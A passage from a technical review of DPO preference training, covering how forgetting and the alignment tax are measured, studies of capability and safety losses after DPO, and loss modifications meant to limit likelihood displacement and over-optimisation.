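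But having many acceptable answers doesn't guarantee safety. There are many ways to refuse an unsafe request, yet in the refusal experiment much of the displaced probability went to compliance rather than to other refusals. The DPO loss fell throughout, as it should, so a developer who watched only the loss would have had no warning. A falling log-probability for the chosen responses would have been a reason to look more closely, but the developer could only have discovered that the model had begun to comply by sampling its answers.

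## What is lost, and how the loss is measured

Developers usually check for damage by comparing average scores on a set of benchmarks before and after training. But an average can stay the same while many individual answers change.

### Gains that hide losses

A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training may have kept the same 700, or it may have lost 150 and gained 150 others. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* that the second case is a real loss, because learning one president's name does not make up for forgetting another's.

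One way to measure the loss is to compare the model's answers to each question before and after training. Forgetting, $F$, is the share of questions that the model answered correctly before training and incorrectly afterwards. Backward transfer, $BT$, is the share that changed from incorrect to correct. The change in average accuracy is $BT-F$, so neither number can be calculated from that change alone.

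Guessing complicates the count on multiple-choice tests, since a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among $k$ options. If its accuracy is $a$, the share of questions it gets right by luck is $(1-a)/(k-1)$. They estimate the forgetting due to chance as

$$F_{\text{chance}}=\frac{1-a_{\text{before}}}{k-1}\,(1-a_{\text{after}})$$

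and subtract it from $F$. Take a test with four options on which accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, with no gains. Lucky guesses made up 6.7% of the original answers, so chance forgetting is $0.067\times0.30=2\%$, and the corrected figure is 8% instead of 10%. (The paper gives about 6% for this example, which does not follow from its formula.) The model really knew 73.3% of the answers at the start, and that is the most it could have forgotten.

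The correction is probably too small. It uses the model's error rate on all questions, but the model gets three in four wrong when it guesses. If accuracy stayed at 80% and the model's knowledge did not change, about 5% of questions would still flip from right to wrong by chance, but the formula would subtract only 1.3%.

Harmon and colleagues applied the measure to almost 30 combinations of model and training stage. Instruction tuning caused low to moderate forgetting, with the highest rates on questions about culture and general knowledge, and clear gains in mathematics. They treat instruction tuning as a single step, so the results do not isolate the effect of DPO. Some of the measured forgetting also reflected a change in how the models answered. Models trained heavily on code sometimes put the answer inside a program, or replied with a number where the test expected a letter. An answer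 marked wrong can therefore mean that the model still has the knowledge but that it has become harder to draw out.

### Ability, default behaviour and execution

*CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measures a wider range of behaviour with 28 existing benchmarks, some of them adapted, and sorts the results into three groups.

| Group | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| CAN | What the model can do with ideal prompting | Knowledge, reasoning, coping with other languages |
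| WILL | What it does by default | Refusing requests, completeness, length, formatting |
| HOW | How reliably it carries out instructions | Output formats, tool calls, long conversations, citations |

Each result is a percentage change from the model before training. A fall of 1–5% counts as minor, 5–10% as moderate, 10–20% as major and anything larger as catastrophic.

Testing only knowledge and instruction following can miss losses in other abilities. In one example, an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on legal data scored 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test, and 0.7% higher on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but its multilingual performance fell by 16.4%.

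Thede and colleagues trained seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on legal and medical data, using either DPO or instruction fine-tuning, a form of SFT. SFT did more damage than DPO in all three model families. DPO largely preserved factual knowledge, but training on the legal data reduced other abilities. Multilingual performance fell by about 9% in some model families, Llama's refusal of unsafe requests fell by 7.1%, and Qwen's tool use fell by 5.3%. Long-document handling stayed largely stable, although it was a weak point of the open model SmolLM3 after its preference training.

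DPO also repaired some of the damage when it followed SFT. Llama's instruction-following was 13.5% below its starting level after SFT, but only 1.7% below after DPO.

These comparisons used different data and learning rates for the two methods, so Thede and colleagues ran a controlled version that matched the number of examples, the mix of subjects, the learning rate and the batch size. DPO's average loss was 2.71%, close to the 2.43% in the main experiments, while SFT's was 12.66%. In the main experiments, they had chosen the learning rates to give similar gains in the target subject. DPO therefore forgot less than SFT both at equal learning rates and at roughly equal gains in the target subject.

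The DPO loss in these experiments included an added SFT term on the chosen responses, with a weight of 0.2. The starting models were already instruction-tuned, so the results may not carry over to a model that has just finished its first SFT stage.

Thede and colleagues attribute DPO's restraint to the reference model. This restraint may also arise because features shared by the chosen and rejected responses partly cancel in the DPO gradient, whereas SFT trains the model to copy all of them.

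### Evidence that DPO does little general damage

Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *Thomson*, a technical report from Thomson Reuters, while adapting large open Qwen models to legal and other professional work. They found that SFT quickly degraded general abilities, even when the training data included general data, and that DPO was "much more robust", so they dropped the separate SFT stage. The report gives no figures for this comparison, but it lists the changes after the first of its two DPO stages.

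| Measure | Change after DPO |
|---|---|
| Multilingual performance | +9.08% |
| Reasoning | +5.09% |
| Safety and values | +4.52% |
| Default behaviour (WILL) | +0.99% |
| Execution (HOW) | −0.26% |
| Coding | −2.92% |
| Writing | −3.29% |

Part of the improvement may be recovery, because further pre-training on specialist text had already weakened some of the models' abilities, and the DPO data included pairs meant to restore them. The training loss also had an SFT term, whose weight varied by dataset. The report shares several authors with *CapTrack*, so it is not fully independent support.

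Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, measured the loss from each of two training stages. They first continued pre-training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on synthetic text about 265 articles, then used a modified form of DPO to improve its recall of that text. Its average score on six general benchmarks fell by 0.071. Continued pre-training accounted for 0.063 of this and the preference stage for 0.008, about a ninth. The other preference methods they tried, including plain DPO, had similarly small effects. However, half of the preference data was general pairs added to prevent forgetting, and they did not measure how much those pairs helped.

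Plain DPO did much more harm to knowledge the model had just acquired. In another experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was taught facts that change over time, such as who holds a post, and tested on both the old and the new facts. Continued pre-training brought overall accuracy to 0.885, and plain DPO then cut it to 0.738. Accuracy on new facts fell from 0.892 to 0.620, while accuracy on old ones barely changed.

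The cause was probably the choice of rejected responses. Yamamoto and Kawahara used a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, but 85% of those rejected answers were factually correct and differed only in style. Plain DPO still made these correct answers less likely. The modified method reverses the preference in such pairs and weights them so that training favours neither style overall. It raised accuracy to 0.982.

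### One training run, three outcomes

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, examined losses on narrow tasks more closely. The tasks all concerned company filings, and the model was Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model that had already gone through SFT on 862 examples, including prose answers, tool calls and category labels.

DPO then trained the model on 549 preference pairs. In 378 of them, the chosen response was a long analytical answer and the rejected one was a shorter version with the numbers, dates and references removed. In the other 171, the rejected response was a tool call with the wrong tool name. Training changed only the LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that were added to a frozen model and made up 0.034% of all parameters.

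The loss for each pair was

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma(m)-0.5\,\ell_\theta(y_w\mid x),\qquad \ell_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the response. The margin $m$ uses log-ratios averaged over tokens, so that longer responses do not count for more, and β was 0.5. The second part of the loss is a retention term, which rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely.

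Yuan tested three tasks with 160 questions each. For extraction, a model had to read a passage and return the company's stock ticker, the section and the filing date. For tool calls, it had to write a correct call in JSON. For routing, it had to choose one label from a fixed list of five.

An ordinary significance test is poorly suited to showing that an ability has survived, because a small study may fail to detect a real loss. Yuan used an equivalence test, which instead assumes that accuracy has changed by at least 5 points. Rejecting that assumption requires the whole 90% confidence interval for the change to lie between −5 and +5 points. Yuan calculated one interval across eight training runs with different random seeds and another across questions, and required both to pass, along with at least seven of the eight individual runs. Yuan fixed these rules before running six of the eight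 seeds, and the verdicts were the same on those six alone.

| Task | Before DPO | After DPO | Change (points) | 90% interval across questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.50% | 96.95% | −0.55 | −1.80 to +0.86 | Preserved |
| JSON tool calls | 98.75% | 95.23% | −3.52 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown to be preserved |
| Routing | 93.75% | 63.59% | −30.16 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not preserved |

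The average loss over the three tasks was about 11 points, which is not representative of the result on any one task. Routing accuracy also varied from 49% to 77% between runs, although all the runs started from the same SFT model.

As intended, the retention term kept the chosen responses about as likely at the end of training as at the start. At least 96% of the margin came from making the rejected responses less likely. The margin reached about 7. With β at 0.5, this means each token of a rejected response became roughly a million times less likely on average. Keeping the chosen responses likely did not protect routing, which was absent from the preference pairs.

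The routing errors changed during training. The table gives averages over the eight runs.

| Margin | Correct | Label not on the list | Wrong label from the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 85.2% | 0.1% | 14.8% |
| 1.09 | 81.6% | 0.7% | 17.7% |
| 3.12 | 58.7% | 19.6% | 21.7% |
| 5.13 | 62.6% | 13.3% | 24.1% |
| 6.73 | 63.6% | 10.6% | 25.8% |

Accuracy fell most sharply between margins of 1 and 3, when the model began to generate nonexistent labels such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. It later recovered slightly because the model generated fewer of these labels, even though it gave the wrong valid label increasingly often. A test at the end of training would have missed the lowest accuracy.

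Changes in probability were a poor guide to changes in accuracy. The log-probability of the correct answer fell by 0.15 per token for extraction, 1.04 for tool calls and 1.47 for routing. The fall for routing was 1.4 times that for tool calls, but the loss of accuracy was nearly nine times as large. In this test the model always gave its most likely next token, so a correct answer could lose a lot of probability without changing the output until another answer became more likely.

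### A false collapse in the scores

Exact matching also overstated the loss in extraction halfway through training. At a margin of about 3, average accuracy was 61.6% when answers had to match the reference exactly, but 98.8% when Yuan's scoring accepted harmless differences, such as "1" where the reference had "Item 1".

Yuan had noticed the problem in a pilot run and set the matching rule before the main experiment, so the rule was not chosen to improve a bad result. The relaxed score shows that the model could still find the information, but the strict score is still useful because a program that expected "Item 1" might fail on "1". In CapTrack's terms, the model kept the ability (CAN) but temporarily lost some reliability in execution (HOW).

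### What Yuan's study leaves open

Yuan suggests that routing declined most because a bare label is so unlike the long answers preferred in most of the pairs. The results fit that explanation, but with only three tasks, others remain possible. At least half of the extraction questions involved a company and section that also appeared in the preference data, which may have helped the model. SFT had also trained the model on tool calls and routing labels but not on the extraction format, and recently learned behaviour may be easier to lose.

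Yuan did not run the training without the retention term, so he or she cannot say whether the term reduced the damage, or whether the damage came from suppressing the rejected responses or from training on the long chosen ones. The study also covers only one small model, trained through adapters on synthetic pairs that were easy to tell apart. Training all the weights on human preferences could produce a different pattern.

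The margin is also hard to compare with those in other studies because Yuan trained the adapters on a compressed 4-bit copy of the model. With the same adapters on the uncompressed model, the margin was about 3 instead of 7.

### Preferences from an earlier round

Developers often run DPO more than once, for example first for helpfulness and then for safety. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the second round erases the effects of the first. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA adapters on two objectives from each of four datasets, in both orders.

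The table shows how well the model retained the first objective. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs for which the model favours the chosen response more strongly than the original model did, so 50% means no overall change.

| Dataset | Order of training | Accuracy on first objective | Average margin on first objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 66.1% → 55.4% | 0.73 → 0.23 |
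| HH-RLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 67.0% → 61.4% | 0.93 → 0.71 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% → 80.1% | 4.05 → 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% → 57.0% | 0.93 → 0.72 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpful, then harmless | 67.3% → 57.4% | 0.62 → 1.23 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmless, then helpful | 95.6% → 95.9% | 14.07 → 16.93 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, then honesty | 85.1% → 87.8% | 8.20 → 15.11 |
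| UltraFeedback | Honesty, then instruction-following | 82.4% → 84.1% | 5.33 → 13.11 |

The second round weakened the first objective in five of the eight cases and strengthened it in three. The UltraFeedback objectives were highly compatible, since training on instruction-following alone had already raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preference for harmless answers was so strong after the first round that training for helpfulness did not weaken it.

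The average is also misleading in the fifth row, where the average margin for helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points. This can happen when some pairs gain a lot and many others lose a little.

Bhandari and colleagues checked whether the second objective pushed the weights directly against the first. The gradients for the two objectives were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and +0.028, where −1 would mean direct opposition. They conclude that direct conflict is probably not the main cause of the loss. That is reasonable but not certain. Two random directions among the 84 million adapter parameters would typically have a cosine of only about 0.0001, so even the small negative values may reflect consistent opposition, which could add up over many steps. The study also scored fixed responses and did not test what the models would write.

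### Side effects on a model's values

Training for one value can shift others. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) asked models to judge actions in everyday scenarios and used the answers to score ten basic human values, such as security, tradition and power. They then measured how closely different values changed together across scenarios. They call the overall figure a tax because coordinated changes make it harder to adjust one value alone, whether or not the side effects are harmful.

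Chen and Shen trained Qwen3-4B to place less weight on power. The best DPO checkpoint improved by 0.125 on the target, with a tax of 0.131, while the best SFT checkpoint improved by 0.029, with a tax of 0.112. By the end of training, DPO's improvement had fallen to 0.109 and its tax had risen to 0.158. Chen and Shen write that SFT achieved the higher gain, which contradicts these figures.

The evidence for a large side effect is weak. As printed, the study's formula cannot give a result below 1, because it includes each value's perfect correlation with itself. The reported figures presumably leave those self-correlations out. If so, a tax of 0.13 corresponds to a typical correlation between two values of only about 0.04. The study usefully points out that success on a target value does not show what has happened to the others, so developers need to test those separately.

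### Longer and shorter answers

In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), an early DPO run on Qwen3-8B lengthened the average response by 49%, from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens.

*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that the DPO gradient favours length if the chosen responses are usually longer than the rejected ones. *AMaPO* (2025) notes that chosen responses do tend to be longer in existing preference datasets.

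*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared GPT-4o's labels for preference pairs with labels from a rule that always prefers the larger model's response. Training on GPT-4o's labels produced answers about 200 characters longer, probably because AI judges tend to favour long answers.

DPO can also shorten answers. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026), it cut an SFT model's responses from 1,254 to 921 tokens while raising its win rate from 9.9% to 38.5%. An instruction-tuned model's responses fell from 580 to 533 tokens, and its win rate rose from 37.6% to 54.0%. Thede and colleagues also found that DPO shortened answers, by up to 6.7%, and counted this as forgetting. Whether a change in length is a loss depends on what users wanted, so it is best to report length separately from accuracy.

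### What decides the size of the loss

The amount of training has a clear effect. Yamamoto and Kawahara ran plain DPO at three learning rates on questions about the 265 articles. Accuracy started at 56.2%.

| Learning rate | Best accuracy during DPO | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 52.8% | 47.0% |
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.0% | 54.6% |
| 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 56.5% | 56.3% |

At the highest rate, the model lost 9 points. Cutting the rate to a quarter prevented the loss but produced no gain. In the same experiment, the modified method gained 3 points at its best checkpoint, so the content of the pairs mattered as well as the amount of training.

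The relation between the preference pairs and the behaviour at risk seems at least as important. In the UltraFeedback experiments, compatible objectives strengthened each other. In Yuan's experiments, training that mostly favoured long prose coincided with the collapse of one-label answers. Including a task in the pairs does not reliably protect it. Yuan's pairs included tool calls, which still got slightly worse, but not extraction, which was preserved.

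Model size is a less consistent factor. Harmon and colleagues generally found less forgetting in larger models, but Thede and colleagues found no steady trend and saw bigger differences between model families. The effect of adding general data is also uncertain. The Thomson models and those of Yamamoto and Kawahara kept most of their general abilities when trained with such data, but neither team ran the same DPO without it. When Thede and colleagues replaced their legal mixture with general data, the models retained some abilities better and others worse.

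## Changing the loss to hold the model in place

Developers can try to limit the damage from DPO by changing its loss, which requires no new data and little extra code. Most of the proposed changes act only on the chosen and rejected responses in the training pairs, so they can prevent likelihood displacement but may not protect abilities that the pairs don't cover.

In the formulas below, $h_w$ and $h_l$ are the log-ratios of the chosen and rejected responses, and $m$ is the DPO margin.

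### Turning β up or down

The trade-off Lu and colleagues found, in which a larger β protected benchmark scores but lowered preference scores, holds for only part of β's range. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied β's effect on preference scores more fully in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β and the DPO, IPO and SLiC (hinge) losses. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

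As the policy's KL divergence from the reference grew, win rates rose and then fell. This decline is called over-optimisation, and earlier researchers had found the same pattern in RLHF. With small values of β, most models peaked after only a quarter of the data, and their summaries then got worse. The smallest model over-optimised almost immediately. IPO, which gives the margin a finite target, stayed closer to the reference and over-optimised less.

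Rafailov and colleagues fitted the win rates with a curve from the RLHF work:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$. A simple quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the existence of a peak matters for choosing β. If a model has drifted past the peak, raising β can improve both its reward and its retention. Only before the peak does a larger β cost reward. Finding the peak requires judging actual outputs, because neither the training loss nor the share of pairs ranked correctly predicted win rates among models of the same size.

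The margin can be misleading. In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) trained three pre-trained 7-billion-parameter models, without prior SFT, at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Pollanen used small sets of test questions to measure whether each model gave the right answer a higher probability than a wrong one. For LLaMA-2-7B, the correlation between the final margin and the logic score was −0.91, so choosing the β with the largest margin would have favoured a model that scored worse on logic. For Mistral-7B, the correlation was +0.27. There were only three logic questions, so neither figure is a reliable guide to reasoning in general.

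Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger pressure to fit the preferences, whereas the usual reading is that it holds the policy closer to the reference model. The Mistral results seem to support the usual reading. The margin rose from 1.4 at the smallest β to 8.3 at the largest, but if these margins include the factor β, as DPO's do by definition, the gap in log-ratios fell from 2,800 to 83. Margins from runs with different values of β are therefore a poor measure of how far each policy has moved.

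Pollanen also reports that damage from a high β persists after β is lowered. Mistral's logic score averaged +0.29 after 200 steps at β = 0.01, but −0.12 when those steps followed 200 steps at β = 0.02. But the second model had twice as much training, which could explain the difference by itself.

### Keeping the chosen response likely

A retention term, like the one in Yuan's experiments, adds an SFT loss on the chosen response, with an adjustable weight $\lambda$:

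$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\frac{\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{|y_w|}\right]$$

Yuan credits this loss to Liu and colleagues, who call it Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO), and cites a related one by Pang and colleagues.

The retention term matters most late in training. With it added, the gradient term that raises the chosen response's log-probability has weight $\beta\sigma(-m)+\lambda/|y_w|$, where $m$ is the margin. With β = 0.1, λ = 0.5 and a 200-token response, the DPO part starts at 0.05 and the retention part is 0.0025. When the margin reaches 5, the DPO part has fallen to 0.0007, so most of the weight comes from the retention term. The retention term keeps the chosen response likely, but it doesn't tie the response's probability to the reference model's and can raise it well above where it started.

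Retention terms do not reliably prevent over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested RPO on Llama-3.2-3B. In summarisation with β = 0.01, RPO's win rate still peaked early and then fell. On a dialogue dataset, GPT-4 preferred RPO's answers to the dataset's chosen responses 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.1% for plain DPO. A different λ might have improved RPO's results.

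Some fall in the chosen responses' probability may be necessary. If SFT trained the reference model on the chosen responses, they resemble samples from that model, and the average of $h_w$ is approximately $-D_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$. The average therefore has to fall as the policy moves away from the reference. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates first rose as the chosen responses became less likely, then declined as their probability fell further.

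DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in 2024, acts only when the chosen response has become less likely than it was under the reference. It subtracts a penalty from the margin:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPOP}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(m-\beta\mu\max(0,-h_w)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mu$ sets the size of the penalty. Above the reference level, the penalty is zero and the loss is the same as DPO's. Below it, a large $\mu$ heavily penalises widening the margin by lowering the probabilities of both responses.

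### Weakening the push against the rejected response

Another approach starts from the reason the chosen response falls. Let $g_w$ and $g_l$ be the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, show that a small DPO step on one pair changes the chosen response's log-probability in proportion to

$$\|g_w\|^2-g_w\cdot g_l$$

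The first part is the effect of raising the chosen response's probability directly, and the second is the side effect on it of lowering the rejected response's probability. Similar responses tend to have similar gradients, so the second part can outweigh the first. This cannot happen if the chosen response's gradient, $g_w$, is longer than the rejected response's, $g_l$. Jian and colleagues therefore combine SFT and DPO in one nested optimisation, with a penalty whenever $g_l$ is longer.

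They also state that the chosen response always gains probability relative to the rejected one. This is true of log-probabilities, whose gap grows in proportion to $\|g_w-g_l\|^2$, but not always of the probabilities themselves, because a likely chosen response can lose more probability than an unlikely rejected response had in total.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, reduce the spillover directly by multiplying the rejected response's log-ratio by a factor $s$ between 0 and 1:

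$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Shift}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma(\beta h_w-s\,\beta h_l)\big]$$

The change in the chosen response's log-probability then becomes proportional to $\|g_w\|^2-s\,g_w\cdot g_l$. A factor below 1 helps if the gradients point in similar directions, as they did for 71.4% of the UltraFeedback test pairs that Yang and colleagues checked, but it also narrows the gap between the two responses. A factor above 1 has the opposite effect, and with $s=1.05$ the model soon produced unreadable text.

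The table shows MT-Bench scores after training on UltraFeedback with a fixed factor.

| Factor $s$ | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before training | 5.64 | 5.88 |
| 0.5 | 6.12 | 6.15 |
| 0.8 | 6.73 | 6.87 |
| 0.9 | 6.74 | 6.73 |
| 0.95 | 6.44 | 6.88 |
| 1 (plain DPO) | 6.51 | 6.88 |

Yang and colleagues tried ten fixed factors. Three beat DPO on Llama, and none did on Qwen. Some schedules that changed the factor during training did better on Qwen, and the best scored 7.04.

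The effect on the chosen responses was much clearer. With $s=0.95$, the model's perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 4.5, against 19.0 for DPO. Lower perplexity means that the model gives a text higher probability, so the chosen responses stayed far more likely than under DPO. But preventing most of the displacement had little visible effect on the quality of the answers. At the same setting, the MT-Bench score was slightly below DPO's on Llama and level with it on Qwen.

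### SquaredPO and the shape of the penalty

The KL divergence belongs to a larger family of measures, the f-divergences:

$$D_f[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\sum_y\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

For KL, $f(t)=t\log t$. Replacing KL with another $f$-divergence changes the DPO margin to $\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)$, where $t_w$ and $t_l$ are the probability ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (Pipano, Sabach and colleagues, 2026) proves that this substitution also works for some nonconvex functions, provided $f'(t)$ falls to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero.

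Their analysis also exposes a weakness in KL. The function $t\log t$, where $t$ is a response's new probability divided by its original one, is lowest at $t=1/e\approx0.37$, so a response adds least to the penalty when its probability has fallen by 63%. A penalty over all responses would still discourage drift, since the probabilities must sum to one. But minimising the DPO loss also solves a second problem, in which the penalty covers only the responses in the data. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward as those in it, every optimal policy for that problem gives both training responses at most 37% of their original probability.

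SquaredPO uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which is lowest at $t=1$, where the response is exactly as likely as it was under the reference. Since $t=e^h$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SquaredPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta e^{-h_w}h_w-\beta e^{-h_l}h_l\big)\Big]$$

This is DPO with a separate β for each response, and each β grows as its response becomes less likely. A fall in the chosen response's probability therefore reduces the margin more and more steeply.

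Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. Among the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.99% became less likely again in the second under DPO, compared with 10.91% under SquaredPO. For a small Qwen model trained on UltraFeedback, the figures were 93.72% and 25.56%. SquaredPO still lowered the probability of chosen responses, but by less than DPO did. In their theory, the condition on the minimum of $f$ is necessary to rule out displacement, but they do not prove that it is sufficient.

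The next table gives win rates against the original Llama model, so 50% means no improvement.

| Epochs of training | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 45.0% |
| 4 | 51.0% | 34.7% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's collapse, but the model hardly improved. After one epoch the two methods also had almost identical MT-Bench and AlpacaEval scores.

Both methods used β = 0.01, but that setting affects them differently. If the chosen response's log-probability stays the same and the rejected one's falls by 5, the SquaredPO margin is already 7.4 and training on that pair has nearly stopped. For DPO to reach the same margin, the rejected response's log-probability would have to fall by 742. Some of SquaredPO's stability could therefore come from stopping sooner, and DPO with a larger β would have been a useful comparison. Pipano and colleagues did not tune SquaredPO's settings,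 so tuning might produce larger gains.

### Moving the reference during training

Some researchers see the fixed reference as an obstacle. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that it can limit performance, because the loss penalises departures from the very model that DPO is supposed to improve. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, update the reference as training proceeds, in one of two ways:

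$$\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\rho\,\theta+(1-\rho)\,\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\ \text{ at every step,}\qquad\text{or}\qquad\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}\leftarrow\theta\ \text{ every } n \text{ steps}$$

where $\theta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ are the reference model's weights and $\rho$ is the share of the current policy mixed into them. Copying the policy into the reference resets every margin to zero. Pairs that had almost stopped influencing training regain their full weight, and the policy can move as far again from its new reference as it did from the old one. The loss anchors the policy to its own recent past and leaves its total distance from the SFT model free.

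Gorbatovski and colleagues accept that updating the reference lets the model move away from the SFT model, and argue that this is beneficial if it improves the results. In summarisation with Pythia 6.9B, updating the reference raised DPO's win rate by 8.4%. They also report that it earned higher ratings than ordinary DPO at the same KL divergence from the SFT model. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the data, while updating the reference reduced the probability of those sequences.

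These results make updating the reference model a promising way to increase reward, but it removes a restraint that might have protected earlier behaviour. Training in stages has a similar effect. *sDPO* (2024) uses progressively better-aligned reference models, built from the SFT model. *Mitigating Visual Hallucinations via Semantic Curriculum Preference Optimization in MLLMs* (2025) trains multimodal models in three stages of increasing difficulty, and the KL penalty returns to zero with each new reference.

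### Reweighting old responses

DPO averages its loss over responses collected before training, which become less typical of the policy as it changes. Nguyen and colleagues correct for this with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. They multiply each pair's loss by

$$w=\min\big(e^{h_w+h_l},\,\epsilon\big)$$

which measures how much more or less likely the policy is than the reference to produce both responses. The cap $\epsilon$ stops a few pairs from dominating the update. (The paper prints a maximum in place of the minimum, but its text describes a cap.)

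The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the pair becomes less likely. If both log-probabilities fall by 5, the weight is $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, and the pair has almost no further influence. The method therefore works like early stopping for individual pairs. It cannot correct the policy's behaviour on responses outside the data, because it has no samples of them to reweight.

In the summarisation test with β = 0.01, most of the alternatives peaked after 30–40% of the data, but importance-weighted DPO held steady or improved over two epochs and stayed much closer to the reference model. On the dialogue dataset, its win rate was 74.0%, about 3 points above DPO's. With β = 0.1, however, it moved further from the reference model than the other methods, though its win rate was higher.

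### Twenty variants in one test

Papers that introduce a new loss usually test it with their own choice of models, data and settings. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, compared plain DPO with 19 alternatives in a single framework. Li trained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct on preference pairs from the model's own attempts at GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and measured accuracy on GSM8K's test questions, running each method five times.

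With 19 comparisons, about one would pass the usual 5% significance threshold by chance even if every method were equally good. Li therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, giving 0.0026. No variant beat DPO at that threshold.

| Method | Accuracy | Difference from DPO (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO (SFT and preference loss, no reference) | 53.89% | +4.12 | 0.013 |
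| DPO-Positive | 53.62% | +3.85 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.36% | +2.59 | 0.061 |
| DPO | 49.76% | – | – |
| SimPO (length-normalised, no reference) | 38.23% | −11.54 | below 0.0001 |

This is a good reason to doubt small gains from a new loss, but it does not show that the variants are equivalent. Li writes that the design had an 80% chance of detecting differences of 1 point, which cannot be right when differences of about 4 points failed the test. A software bug had also kept the random seed from changing the data order. After fixing it, Li reran five methods with three seeds each, and IPO averaged 52.2% compared with 49.1% for DPO. That gap is about five times the larger of the two methods' standard deviations, so IPO may have a real advantage on this task.

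The ranking does not carry over to larger models either. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO was the best of the five methods tested, scoring 85.8% to DPO's 83.9%. Li's variants did not include DPO-Shift or SquaredPO.

### Displacement and unrelated abilities

Li's main comparison uses GSM8K accuracy, which measures improvement on the trained task, so it cannot show which loss best preserves other abilities. Li also ran three general benchmarks on the original 1.5B model and six trained versions of it, including those trained with DPO, IPO and SimPO. The trained versions' average scores all stayed within 0.3 points of the original's 59.3%, so there was almost no alignment tax on these tests for a better loss to prevent.

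Where a tax exists, preventing displacement may not remove it. The table gives the loss on that pair for policy A, which makes the chosen response more likely, and policy B, which makes it 22,000 times less likely. The losses are calculated with β = 0.1, assuming a chosen response of 100 tokens.

| Loss | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| DPO with retention term, λ = 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
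| DPO-Positive, μ = 5 | 0.007 | 0.693 |
| DPO-Shift, $s$ = 0.8 | 0.016 | 0.022 |
| SquaredPO | about 0 | about 0 |
| Importance-weighted DPO | about 0 | about 0 |

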